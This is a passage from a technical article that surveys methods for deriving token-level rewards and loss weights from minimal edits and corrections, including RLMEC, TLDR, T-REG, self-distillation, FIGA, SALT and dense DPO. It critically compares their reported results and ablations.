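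During reinforcement learning the rewriter doesn't have to produce a new text. Its prompt contains the question, the reference solution and the policy's attempt. A program goes through the attempt token by token and reads off the probability $p$ that the rewriter would write the same token at that point. Since the rewriter has learned to copy whatever doesn't need changing, correct tokens should have a high probability and wrong ones a low probability. The reward is $p-0.5$, clipped to a range that depends on whether the attempt reached the right answer:

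| Rewriter's probability $p$ | $p-0.5$ | Reward in a wrong solution | Reward in a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.10 | 0 |

In a wrong solution, the rewards range from −0.1 to 0, so training discourages only the suspect tokens. In a correct solution, they range from 0 to 0.5, so no token is penalized. Because penalties are capped, every token with a probability below 0.4 gets the same −0.1.

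In one example from the paper, each term in a number series is six times the previous one. The model described the rule correctly but chose answer B instead of C, so only the letter needed correcting. Chen and colleagues report that an ordinary PPO setup with a value model gave lower rewards to the earlier, correct words, whereas their rewriter better indicated which tokens were right.

RLMEC also trains the policy to imitate the rewritten solution. A Levenshtein alignment finds the tokens that the rewriter replaced or added, and these get a weight of $\gamma$ in the imitation loss. The other tokens, which were already in the attempt, get a smaller weight of $\phi\gamma$. This weighting uses a diff, while the token-level rewards come only from probabilities.

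Chen and colleagues removed these components one at a time from a 13-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to commonsense questions (ECQA), school science questions (ARC), school maths exercises (GSM8K) and the maths questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
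| Imitation only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, no token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Full method | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Full method without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

Token-level supervision raises scores by 0.6 to 0.7 points on three of the tests and lowers the GSM8K score by 0.2 points. The gains amount to about 15 of the 2,194 questions in ECQA and 6 of the 974 in MMLU maths. Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell such small differences from chance.

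Imitation matters far more. Without it, the GSM8K score falls to 7.35%, far below the starting model's. Chen and colleagues argue that this happens because there are too many possible solutions for the policy to find the right ones from token-level rewards alone. The clipping probably contributes too, since a penalty only makes a wrong token less likely, while the rewritten solution shows what to write instead.

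The rewritten solutions are useful even without token weights. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on a mixture that included these solutions, giving every token equal weight. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this simpler method averaged 38.12% on the maths tests, compared with 38.23% for RLMEC. RLMEC had a clearer lead with a 13-billion-parameter model (44.31% against 42.96%) and on question answering at both sizes. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, much of the benefit seems to come from having corrections, and less from knowing where the changes are.

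A larger rewriter doesn't necessarily give better rewards. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 62.12% on question answering when trained with a rewriter of the same size, and 61.32% with a 13-billion-parameter rewriter. Chen and colleagues suggest that a rewriter based on the same model as the policy has a distribution over words closer to the policy's. If so, some of the larger rewriter's penalties were for phrasing it wouldn't have generated itself, even though its edits were supposed to be minimal.

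### Starting from correct text

All these methods depend on an editor who changes only what is wrong. To avoid this, a person or program can start from a correct text and add errors to it. The diff then marks the added errors, and since these are already known, edit precision and edit recall should both be close to perfect.

*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on minimal edits for models that describe images. A language model that couldn't see the images edited answers to questions about pictures and human-written captions. It changed one detail at a time, introducing one of eight kinds of error, such as turning a yellow object blue, one duck into four, or "left of" into "right of". A second prompt checked that the result was not just a paraphrase. A diff then labelled the changed tokens bad and all others good, and a vision-language model learned to predict these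 labels.

The best version classified 98.9% of tokens correctly, but this figure means little because more than 95% of tokens are good. A more useful measure is average precision on the bad tokens, which is high only if the model ranks bad tokens above good ones. The best version scored 45.7 out of 100, compared with 19.7 for a prompted GPT-4o. Fu and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on the same data with one label per response. It judged 86.7% of whole responses correctly, while the token-level model judged 88.2% correctly.

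These tests used artificial errors like the ones in the training data. Models' own errors may differ, and they aren't limited to eight fixed kinds. Fu and colleagues therefore had people check the token-level predictions on 100 samples with captions from three other models. False negatives occurred in 8.7% to 10.5% of sentences.

The predictions also helped GPT-4V correct its own captions. The reward model flagged 25 of 800 captions. When GPT-4V received the flagged words, it revised 21 of the 25, and human judges found 12 better and 2 worse. When it was only asked to check the captions, it revised 15, of which 2 were better and 2 worse. Human annotators also worked faster with the flagged words, taking 33 seconds to fix a caption instead of 111. But Fu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the annotators' corrections, and an annotator who looks mainly at the flagged words may miss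 other errors.

Fu and colleagues found that training the reward model improved the underlying vision-language model. They did not use the rewards in PPO. To make the model generate text again, they replaced the part that predicts labels with the original output layer and kept a fraction of the weight changes. With a quarter of the changes, the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a counting test rose from 55.0% to 67.5%. Keeping all the changes reduced a smaller model's accuracy on the same test from 69.2% to 12.5%. *TLDR* also reports large drops in false statements, but it used its own reward model to count the statements.

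Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, turned this side effect into the main method. They trained language models to recognise inserted errors in summaries, then discarded the classifier and used the changed model to write new summaries. An automatic fact-checker scored these summaries on 11 datasets not used in training. The method had the best average across three models. It also beat DPO and a version with one label for the whole summary, which suggests that labelling where the errors are helps here.

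Huang and colleagues also replaced the labels with random ones to test whether the labels mattered. The Llama and Gemma models got much worse, as expected if the labels carry the information. The third model, Qwen3-8B, still improved on its untrained version, so its gains with the real labels are weaker evidence that token labels help.

This affects Huang and colleagues' translation experiment, which is especially relevant because its labels came from the post-edits in MLQE-PE. The method again did best on new texts, but they ran the experiment only with Qwen3-8B. It would be good to see it repeated with random tags or another model.

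Introducing errors on purpose has since spread to other kinds of reward. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) has a language model edit a response that follows an instruction, such as a formatting rule, so that it breaks the instruction with as few changes as possible. The resulting examples help train a network to find the tokens relevant to each instruction. This works for requirements that are easy to break deliberately, but it is less clear how to create a realistic example of a subtle misjudgement, or of missing information that only an expert would notice.

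### Rewards from two prompts

Recent methods often use no rewritten text. A language model can estimate how likely a token is to survive a revision without writing it. RLMEC already takes its token-level rewards from probabilities, but it first has to train a rewriter on examples.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, need no such training. They give a model an existing answer along with a request to make it better, and separately the same answer with a request to make it worse. For each token of the answer, let $a$ be its probability under the first prompt and $b$ its probability under the second. The token-level reward is

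$$\hat r_t=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{a}{b}\Big)-\frac12=\frac{a}{a+b}-\frac12$$

A token's reward lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and is 0 when both prompts make the token equally likely. If "2012" has a probability of 0.02 under the first prompt and 0.06 under the second, its reward is −0.25. The model processes the answer only twice, and there is no diff to compute.

The prompts define a better answer as more helpful, correct, coherent or concise, which leaves plenty of room for taste. For example, "it cuts the risk of stroke by half" could get negative rewards just for being longer than necessary. The model must also have learned that 2012 is wrong, or nothing would lead it to assign the year a lower probability in a better answer.

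Zhou and colleagues train with DPO and add a term that makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. With Llama 3 8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, the win rate rose from 35.9% to 40.3%. The gains with Gemma 2 9B were smaller, at 1.4 and 1.6 points.

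Two variants make it less certain that the prompts are responsible for the gain. In one, Zhou and colleagues replaced the prompted token-level rewards with rewards from a DPO model. This gave 49.8% on AlpacaEval, most of the gain, but only 36.9% on Arena-Hard. In the other, they kept the prompted rewards but dropped a weight that strengthens the extra term for pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. The scores fell to 48.0% and 35.1%, so the method depends heavily on that weight. They acknowledge that they did not systematically measure how accurate the token-level rewards are, but they show three examples in which their rewards look better than DPO's.

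Another way to avoid rewriting is to start from an existing reward model. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, and estimates how much replacing each token with a blank would change the score. The method approximates these changes for all tokens at once. It needed a quarter to a third as many training steps to match the best accuracy of training on final answers alone. It needs no corrections, but it depends on a process reward model that is reliable for the task.

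### Rescoring a response after feedback

A model can also judge its own response in the light of a correction. In self-distillation, as researchers now use the term, one model plays two roles. As the student, it answers a question. As the teacher, it receives the question along with some feedback $f$ and recomputes the probability of each token in the student's answer. The feedback can be a correct answer, a failed test or an error message from a compiler, as *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) notes. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the change in log-probability as the token's advantage:

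$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A token that the feedback makes less likely has a negative advantage. In one example, a user wants a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes code that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in context, the model gives low probability to the part of the code that sets the upper limit, and its other probabilities barely change. This locates the error much as a diff would, without anyone having to write the corrected code.

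Hübotter and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, which gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, on recent programming contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of them after self-distillation and 41.2% after GRPO. They also tested a version that averaged the advantages over each response, which kept the feedback but removed its location. This version did better than GRPO but worse than the full method, so both the feedback and its location seem to matter. The full method also had the benefit of adjusting the probabilities of about 100 alternatives at each position, while a token-level reward normally applies only to the token that the model wrote.

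The method needs a model that can make good use of feedback. It improved slightly on GRPO for small Qwen3 models but did worse than GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

The advantages of all tokens sum to $\log\pi(y\mid x,f)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which measures how much more likely the feedback makes the whole response. When the feedback is a correct solution, this sum partly measures how closely the response resembles that solution, including its wording, so taste still affects the advantages even though no editor is involved.

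Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested this on maths problems. In one condition, the teacher received a reference solution by a stronger model. In the other, it received the student's own solution, corrected by a critic model. The critic was told to copy the correct steps word for word, replace the first wrong step and continue in the student's style, which is close to a minimal edit.

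The reference solution and the near-copy produced very different token-level rewards. When the student's solution was entirely correct, the near-copy gave positive advantages throughout, but the reference solution gave nearly every token a negative advantage because it used a different approach and different wording. When the student made a mistake, the near-copy produced a sharp drop at the tokens following the wrong step, while the reference solution penalised almost every token. Snover and colleagues found a similar contrast between post-edits and independent translations, but an alignment program can't be the cause here because none was used.

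After training with the near-copy, the model solved the problem in 35.8% of attempts, compared with 30.6% after training with the reference solution and 19.7% after GRPO. The test set had only 30 problems with 12 attempts each, so the first two results differ by 19 attempts. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint separately for each score, and chose training problems on which they expected self-distillation to do well. The plots of token-level rewards are more convincing than the ranking, although they are also selected examples.

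Kara and Ersoy also found that the advantages depend on which text the critic copies into its feedback. If the critic wrote that a step was correct without copying it, the advantages for that step turned negative. If it copied the whole solution, including the wrong step, and then added a correction, the advantages were mostly positive even where the student was wrong. They argue that language models tend to continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the prompt, so copying text into the feedback raises its probability whether it is right or wrong. Hübotter and colleagues similarly found that adding the student's own attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the trained model's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%.

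This changes how RLMEC should be interpreted, because its rewriter also has the wrong attempt in its prompt. Training on minimal corrections presumably teaches the rewriter when to stop copying that attempt. Without such training, whether a model stops copying at the right point depends on the form of the prompt.

A model can sometimes locate an error without detailed feedback. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the model in the teacher's role gets only the student's response and whether the answer was right. When the answer is wrong, most of the difference between teacher and student falls on a small share of the tokens, whereas it is spread much more evenly when the answer is right. In one worked example, the tokens of a faulty argument from symmetry received the penalties. This concentration shows that the model singles out particular tokens as the error, though it can single out the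 wrong ones.

The strongest evidence against these methods comes from *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), which tests five ways of turning a teacher's probabilities into token-level rewards. On AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, GRPO with no token-level information scored 64.2%, while the five alternatives scored between 24.2% and 33.9%. The alternatives produced complete final answers more often than GRPO, so unfinished solutions don't explain the gap. Feedback written for a different attempt at the same problem didn't give reliable scores either.

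Differences between the tasks may explain why these results are hard to reconcile with Hübotter and colleagues' gains. An error message about a program often points to a specific line, while feedback on a long proof or calculation can change the probabilities of many harmless words. A separate analysis in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* supports this explanation. Between 57% and 71% of the total magnitude of the token advantages fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next. Uncertainty can mean that the model is about to make a mistake, but it can also mean that there are several good ways to continue, and a teacher that has read someone else's solution will favour one of them.

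## Weighted imitation of corrected text

Training on the corrections themselves, with each token weighted according to the diff, is simpler than fitting a reward model. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo et al.) proposes FIGA, which makes the words an editor added more probable and the words the editor removed less probable. FIGA samples no new responses during training and does not compare whole responses with each other.

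### FIGA's loss

As before, $C_w$ contains the tokens the edit added and $C_l$ those it removed or replaced. Here $K$ covers the kept tokens only as they appear in the correction, and $p_t$ is the policy's probability for token $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\sum_{t\in C_w}\log p_t\;-\;\gamma\sum_{t\in K}\log p_t\;+\;\beta\sum_{t\in C_l}\log p_t$$

With $\alpha=\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, this is ordinary fine-tuning on the correction. Guo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 0, so the kept words don't count.

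In the stroke example, the loss raises the probability of seven words in the correction ("2015", "halves", "stroke", "in", "adults", "under" and "65"). It also lowers the probability of eight words in the original, at half the strength. This works well for the year because "2012" and "2015" follow the same words, so probability moves from the wrong year to the right one.

For "stroke" it does harm, because the loss lowers the word's probability after "it cuts the risk of", where the word was correct. That probability has to go to other words, and the loss doesn't control which, so the model could become more likely to write "it cuts the risk of cancer". The loss also raises the probability of "stroke" after "halves", but the two effects offset each other only as far as the network generalises from one phrase to the other.

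### Where the corrections came from

Guo and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, answer many prompts. They kept 17,333 cases in which a reward model scored Alpaca's answer low and an existing reference answer high. ChatGPT then chose one of four reasons why Alpaca's answer was worse (inaccuracy, lack of detail, poor structure, or something else, such as harmful content) and revised the answer using the reference.

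The revision prompts asked for the smallest possible edit distance, but the revisions still averaged 39 edit operations in texts of roughly 140 tokens. Much of this editing was not meant to fix wrong words. The prompt for answers that lacked detail allowed ChatGPT to swap in synonymous wording from the reference, and the prompt for poorly structured answers asked it to rephrase them. The diff marks every word replaced in this way for a penalty.

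Even so, the revisions were better training material than the references, which were on average 76 edit operations away from Alpaca's answers. Using the references directly lowered FIGA's average score from 34.9 to 31.1, slightly below Alpaca's 31.7.

### Which words to encourage

The average covers seven measures, including MMLU, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and the reward model's score multiplied by ten. The table shows how the average changes with the choice of tokens.

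| Training | Average | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 31.7 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Full FIGA | 34.9 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| Kept words also count, with weight 0.3 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 41.2 |
| No penalty | 34.2 | 37.0 | 41.0 |
| No penalty, bag-of-words rule | 32.7 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| No penalty, words chosen by ChatGPT | 31.6 | 24.4 | 39.0 |
| Penalty on every deleted word | 28.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
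| Penalty on low-confidence deletions only | 29.3 | 27.2 | 30.2 |

The bag-of-words rule, which encourages a word only if it appears nowhere in the original, scored 1.5 points lower than the diff. The rule seems sensible in the stroke correction, where it would skip "stroke" and the second "in". But in a long answer, most of the common words appear somewhere in the original, so the rule probably trains the model on scattered rare words instead of whole phrases.

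The result for ChatGPT is more surprising because it judged directly which words had improved the answer, yet its choices still did worse than the diff's. Perhaps it was bad at scoring single words. Imitation may also work better on complete phrases, including words that contribute little on their own. In that case, the diff's success isn't evidence that each word it selected mattered.

The penalty adds 0.7 points to the average, all from TruthfulQA, since the other six measures combined got slightly worse. TruthfulQA scores were also volatile. Full FIGA scored 26.3 with 4,000 training examples, well below the untrained model, and 42.0 with all 17,333.

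### The confidence filter

The loss above leaves out a filter that FIGA depends on. FIGA penalises a deleted token only if its negative log-probability is below 0.6, which means the model gave it a probability above about 0.55. Penalising every deleted token lowers the average from 34.9 to 28.1, and penalising only the less probable ones gives 29.3.

One interpretation is that many raw deletions don't mark errors. When a model writes a low-probability word, it usually had several acceptable options and sampling happened to pick that one. An editor who replaces the word may just be choosing another of those options. If the model was nearly certain of a word and the editor still removed it, the deletion is more likely to reflect a real fault. Guo and colleagues give a similar reason for the filter, and the revision prompts given to ChatGPT make it plausible that many of the deleted words were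 not errors.

But the filter doesn't reliably find errors either. A model that hasn't learned when the drug was approved will spread its probability over many years, so "2012" could easily fall below the threshold and go unpenalized. "Of" is almost certain after "it cuts the risk", so the filter would leave the penalty on a harmless preposition.

The penalty's formula suggests a rival explanation. Since $\log p$ has no lower limit, training can always reduce the loss further by making a deleted token less probable. For each unit of weight, FIGA's penalty lowers the token's logit, the raw score that the network converts to a probability, with a gradient of magnitude $1-p$. The alternative unlikelihood penalty, $-\log(1-p)$, lowers it with a gradient of magnitude $p$.

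| Probability of the deleted token | Push from FIGA's penalty | Push from unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

FIGA's penalty is therefore strongest on tokens the model would hardly ever write, and it stays strong as they become rarer, whereas the unlikelihood penalty fades once a token is improbable. The filter removes exactly the tokens that FIGA penalizes most, so it would help even if every deleted word were a real error. Guo and colleagues also cite the instability of training on negative examples as a reason for adding the filter.

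The MMLU scores support this second explanation. Without the filter, the score fell from 40.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Penalising harmless phrasing might make a model write awkwardly, but it seems unlikely to erase most of what the model knew about unrelated subjects. The inverted filter doesn't help decide between the explanations, because the tokens it keeps are both more likely to be harmless and pushed down hardest. A better test would penalise every deletion in the same data with unlikelihood.

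FIGA also did badly in a later comparison by Chen and colleagues, who developed RLMEC, even though their paper shares a corresponding author with *Beyond Imitation*. FIGA lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average on question answering from 58.89% to 54.88%, and a 13-billion-parameter model's from 64.70% to 55.15%. Ordinary fine-tuning left both averages almost unchanged. Without ablations, it isn't clear whether the penalty or the zero weight on kept words caused the drops.

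### SALT and edits made at work

In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) tested unlikelihood on human corrections. The language model T5-small drafted parts of medical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and scribes edited the drafts as part of their normal work, without instructions on how to edit. The training set had 1,279 drafts from 70 notes. The edits changed only about 6% of the tokens on average, much less than ChatGPT's revisions for FIGA.

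The method, SALT, aligns each draft with its edited version. It raises the probability of every word in the edited version, whether new or kept. In the draft, it raises the probability of the kept words again and lowers that of the changed ones. With equal weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\in C_w\cup K}\log p_t\;-\;\sum_{t\in K_l}\log p_t\;-\;\sum_{t\in C_l}\log(1-p_t)$$

where $K_l$ contains the kept tokens as they appear in the draft. The formula printed in the paper applies the penalty function to inserted words too, which contradicts the paper's description, so the version here follows the description.

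SALT treats unchanged words as verified by the editor. This relies heavily on editors correcting every error. If an editor overlooks an error, FIGA ignores it, but SALT reinforces it in both the original and the edited text.

Yao and colleagues measured how closely new summaries matched the edited ones, in words (ROUGE-1) and in medical concepts. The scores are averages over five random seeds.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Medical concepts |
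|---|---|---|
| Edited versions only | 57.77 | 61.02 |
| Edited versions only, inserted words count more | 57.84 | 60.81 |
| Edited versions only, inserted words count less | 57.70 | 61.06 |
| Drafts only | 57.57 | 61.09 |
| Edited versions and drafts | 58.39 | 62.13 |

Changing the weight of inserted words made almost no difference. Adding the drafts raised scores by 0.6 and 1.1 points, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap. SALT also penalises low-probability tokens, but its scores don't collapse as FIGA's do without the filter. That fits the instability explanation, but the penalty also had fewer chances to cause a collapse because so few words were changed.

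The gain may depend on correcting a model's own mistakes. When Yao and colleagues trained T5-large on the same data, adding the drafts, which T5-large hadn't written, lowered its ROUGE-1 from 64.28 to 63.47.

They also counted how often new summaries used the words that editors had deleted or inserted. Compared with training on edited versions only, SALT reduced the use of deleted words by 5%, but it also reduced the use of inserted words by 7%. For medical concepts, it reduced the use of deleted ones by only 1% and increased the use of inserted ones by 7%. The penalty therefore seems to have affected general wording more than clinical content, which would make sense if many deletions were about phrasing.

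SALT also did better than DPO on these edits. With GPT-2, it scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.379 for the better of two DPO settings. Yao and colleagues attribute this to DPO penalising the whole draft, and suggest restricting its penalty to the changed words. *TD-DPO* (2026) similarly reweights the changed tokens of the rejected response.

To get more data, Yao and colleagues treated independently written summaries as if they were edits of the model's drafts. About 46% of the tokens then counted as changed, so they penalised only runs of two or more, because single changed tokens were often punctuation or plural endings. In the stroke sentence, with each word as one token, this rule would exempt "2012", the only factual error, but penalise "of stroke by half".

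Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an editor was fixing an error or following a personal preference. They say that deployments need to separate the two, because only error corrections are suitable for improving the model for everyone.

*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao et al., 2024) replaced the clinicians with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models either improved the factual accuracy of a weaker model's hospital discharge summaries or added errors to correct ones. Training Llama 2 7B on these edits raised a factuality score by 2.0% with SALT and 1.4% with DPO.

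A doctor and two medical students checked the editing instructions in a sample of ten. When GPT-4 was supposed to improve a summary, they judged 52% of its additions to be factual improvements, but only 12% of its omissions. This is more direct evidence, though from a very small sample, that deletions don't reliably mark errors, yet SALT still penalises the omitted words.

### Later methods for code and text editing

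Several later methods keep the extra weight on some tokens of the corrected text but drop the penalty. Fan, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIT*, start from correct programs and have a stronger model write a subtly wrong version of each. They train only on the correct version, giving unchanged tokens a weight of 1 and changed tokens a weight of

$$w=2-\left|\frac{\bar p_w-\bar p_l}{\bar p_w+\bar p_l}\right|$$

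Here $\bar p_w$ and $\bar p_l$ are the average probabilities of the changed tokens in the correct and the wrong program. If the two averages are equal, the weight is 2. If they are 0.9 for the correct program and 0.1 for the wrong one, the weight falls to 1.2, since the model has little left to learn. But because of the absolute value, the weight is also 1.2 when the averages are reversed and the model is confidently wrong. FIGA's filter selects such confident mistakes for a penalty.

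On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model SemCoder-S solved 83.5% after this training and 79.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of six problems. For another model, MagiCoderS-DS, the difference was three problems.

*PAFT* (Yang, Jin et al., 2026) uses the opposite weighting for program repair, giving unchanged tokens twice the weight of changed ones. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 10.1% of attempted repairs passed the tests, compared with 8.3% when all tokens had equal weight. The average repair also changed 81 characters instead of 111. Raising the weight of unchanged tokens to 4 lowered the success rate to 8.2%, and ignoring unchanged tokens, as FIGA does, also made results worse.

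The best weights probably differ because the tasks differ. A repair model has the faulty program in its prompt and must learn to copy most of it. FIGA's model has only the user's request in its prompt, and it has already generated the kept words itself.

*HyperEdit* (2025), a method for editing text on request, adds a second loss to ordinary fine-tuning. This loss is averaged over the inserted and replaced tokens, so the total extra weight is the same whether an edit changes one word or fifty.

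| Method | Added words | Kept words | Removed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGA | 1 | 0 | Penalty of 0.5 if the model was confident |
| SALT | 1 | 1, in both texts | Unlikelihood with weight 1 |
| FAIT | 1 to 2 | 1 | Ignored |
| HyperEdit | Ordinary loss plus a shared extra | Ordinary loss | Ignored |
| PAFT | 1 | 2 | Ignored |

Other work changes how errors are labeled. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses diffs to mark faulty code but excludes whitespace and comments, because changing them doesn't affect what a program does. When a repair only inserts code, it marks the nearest line after the insertion as faulty. Prose has no equally simple test for harmless changes. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) has GPT-4o mark the unfaithful spans in summaries instead of using a diff.

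### Undoing edits before training

SALT came from Abridge, a company that makes software for drafting medical notes. Three years later, Jeong and colleagues, several of them also at Abridge, objected that SALT assumes every clinician edit is suitable for training. In their method, a language model splits each correction into single-purpose edits and labels them, and a program undoes the unsuitable ones. They then use ordinary fine-tuning, without token weights, on the resulting text.

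Suppose the source material gives the year 2015 but doesn't mention age. This method would undo the age limit as unsupported and "halves stroke risk" as a personal preference, leaving:

> The drug was approved in 2015 and it cuts the risk of stroke by half

Training on this text reinforces "stroke" where FIGA and SALT would penalise it.

Real clinical edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit drafts of hospital summaries to match the content and style of summaries by real clinicians. Training on all the edits brought three models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the patients' records. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Undoing edits the records didn't support before training kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of faithfulness. Nurse practitioners checked summaries of ten hospital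 stays and found the ones from this version at least as faithful as the untrained model's in nine cases.

Undoing personal edits as well gave the best faithfulness scores for two of the three models but reduced their gains in matching the clinicians' content, so some of the edits labelled as personal probably contained useful information. The labels were also unreliable. The labelling model agreed with the nurse practitioners on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, and the nurse practitioners were unanimous in only 16.

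## Preference losses that weight the changed tokens

DPO can train a model on a correction and its original as a preference pair without a diff. Several methods use a diff to give changed words more weight than the words around them. Whether this helps depends partly on how much of the unchanged text DPO already ignores.

### What DPO does without a diff

DPO widens the gap $s_w-s_l$ between the scores of the correction and the original. Each score is a sum of token log-ratios, $d_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, and those of a shared opening cancel. If the opening has $k$ tokens, the gap is

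$$s_w-s_l=\sum_{t=k+1}^{T_w} d_t^{\,w}\;-\sum_{t=k+1}^{T_l} d_t^{\,l}$$

In the stroke pair, everything before the year cancels. Training makes the remaining nine words of the correction more probable and the remaining ten words of the original less probable. Of these 19 words, 15 are changed. The other four are "and" and "risk", which each appear once in each version. As in Xu and colleagues' reward model, they don't cancel exactly, because they follow different words in the two versions.

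DPO therefore already concentrates on the changed words in this pair. It would do so less if the editor had corrected only the year. Each version would then have ten words from the year onwards, nine of them unchanged. The earlier an edit comes in a long response, the more unchanged text remains in the loss.

The count overstates the influence of those 18 words. As with FIGA's penalty, the push on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so a word the model was nearly certain of has little effect. The opposite pushes on the two copies of a kept word also largely offset each other, though they cancel exactly only before the first edit.

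DPO also handles an omission at the end of a text well. If the editor only adds "in adults under 65", the terms for all 15 original words cancel. The loss raises the probability of the new words and the end marker after them, and lowers the probability of the end marker after "half", where the model stopped too early.

### Dense DPO

Yu and colleagues argue that corrected segments reveal the annotator's judgement more directly than unchanged ones and should therefore count for more. Their dense DPO, the training method in RLHF-V, replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average:

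$$\log\pi^{\text{dense}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log p_t+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log p_t\Big],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma\,|C|$$

Here $U$ contains the unchanged tokens of a response and $C$ the changed ones. The experiments use $\gamma = 5$. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer responses from getting higher scores. The loss is otherwise the ordinary DPO loss.

Both versions of the stroke sentence have seven unchanged words. The correction has seven changed words, so its $N$ is 7 + 5 × 7 = 42. The original has eight changed words, so its $N$ is 47. The table shows the weight of each word's log-ratio in the gap, with a plus sign for words that training makes more probable.

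| Words | Ordinary DPO | Dense DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The shared opening | 0 | +0.003 |
| "and" and "risk" in the correction | +1 | +0.024 |
| "and" and "risk" in the original | −1 | −0.021 |
| Changed words in the correction | +1 | +0.119 |
| Changed words in the original | −1 | −0.106 |

The shared opening no longer cancels exactly, because 1/42 and 1/47 differ. The remainder is negligible in this pair, but it grows when an edit adds or removes many words. Suppose again that the editor only adds "in adults under 65". Then $N$ is 35 for the correction and 15 for the original, so each of the 15 original words has a net weight of 1/35 − 1/15, or −0.038. The total downward push on these words equals the upward push on the four new ones, whereas ordinary DPO would not push on the original words at all. Dividing by $N$ causes this side effect, since the shared text would otherwise cancel for any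 $\gamma$.

Yu and colleagues gave 1,400 prompts to Muffin, a model that describes images and answers questions about them, and had annotators correct its responses. The annotators corrected 2.65 segments per response on average. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

The best-known result, a 34.8% fall in hallucinations, is the relative fall in the share of responses with a hallucinated object, from 33.6% to 21.9% on a test of 146 items that people checked. The share with any type of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, or by about a quarter.

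An ablation compares dense with ordinary DPO. Here are the results as numbers of responses out of 146, converted from the published percentages:

| Training | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 109 | 49 | 24 | 38 |
| Fine-tuning on image questions only | 95 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 84 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Corrections with dense DPO | 81 | 32 | 11 | 21 |

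Ordinary DPO also reduces object hallucinations by 34.8%, so that reduction isn't evidence that token weights help. Overall, dense DPO hallucinates in three fewer responses than ordinary DPO, doing better on positions and worse on numbers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the weighting helps, but a difference of three responses out of 146 could easily be chance.

The evidence for the corrections themselves is stronger. Yu and colleagues also trained models on up to 2,200 ranked pairs from another project. Their model trained on 200 corrections hallucinated about as rarely as one trained on roughly ten times as many rankings.

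### Weighting edits in grammar correction

Diff-based weights should work best in grammatical error correction, where the task is to fix mistakes with as few changes as possible. *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction* (Liang, Yang et al., 2025) tested them on this task with 7-billion-parameter models.

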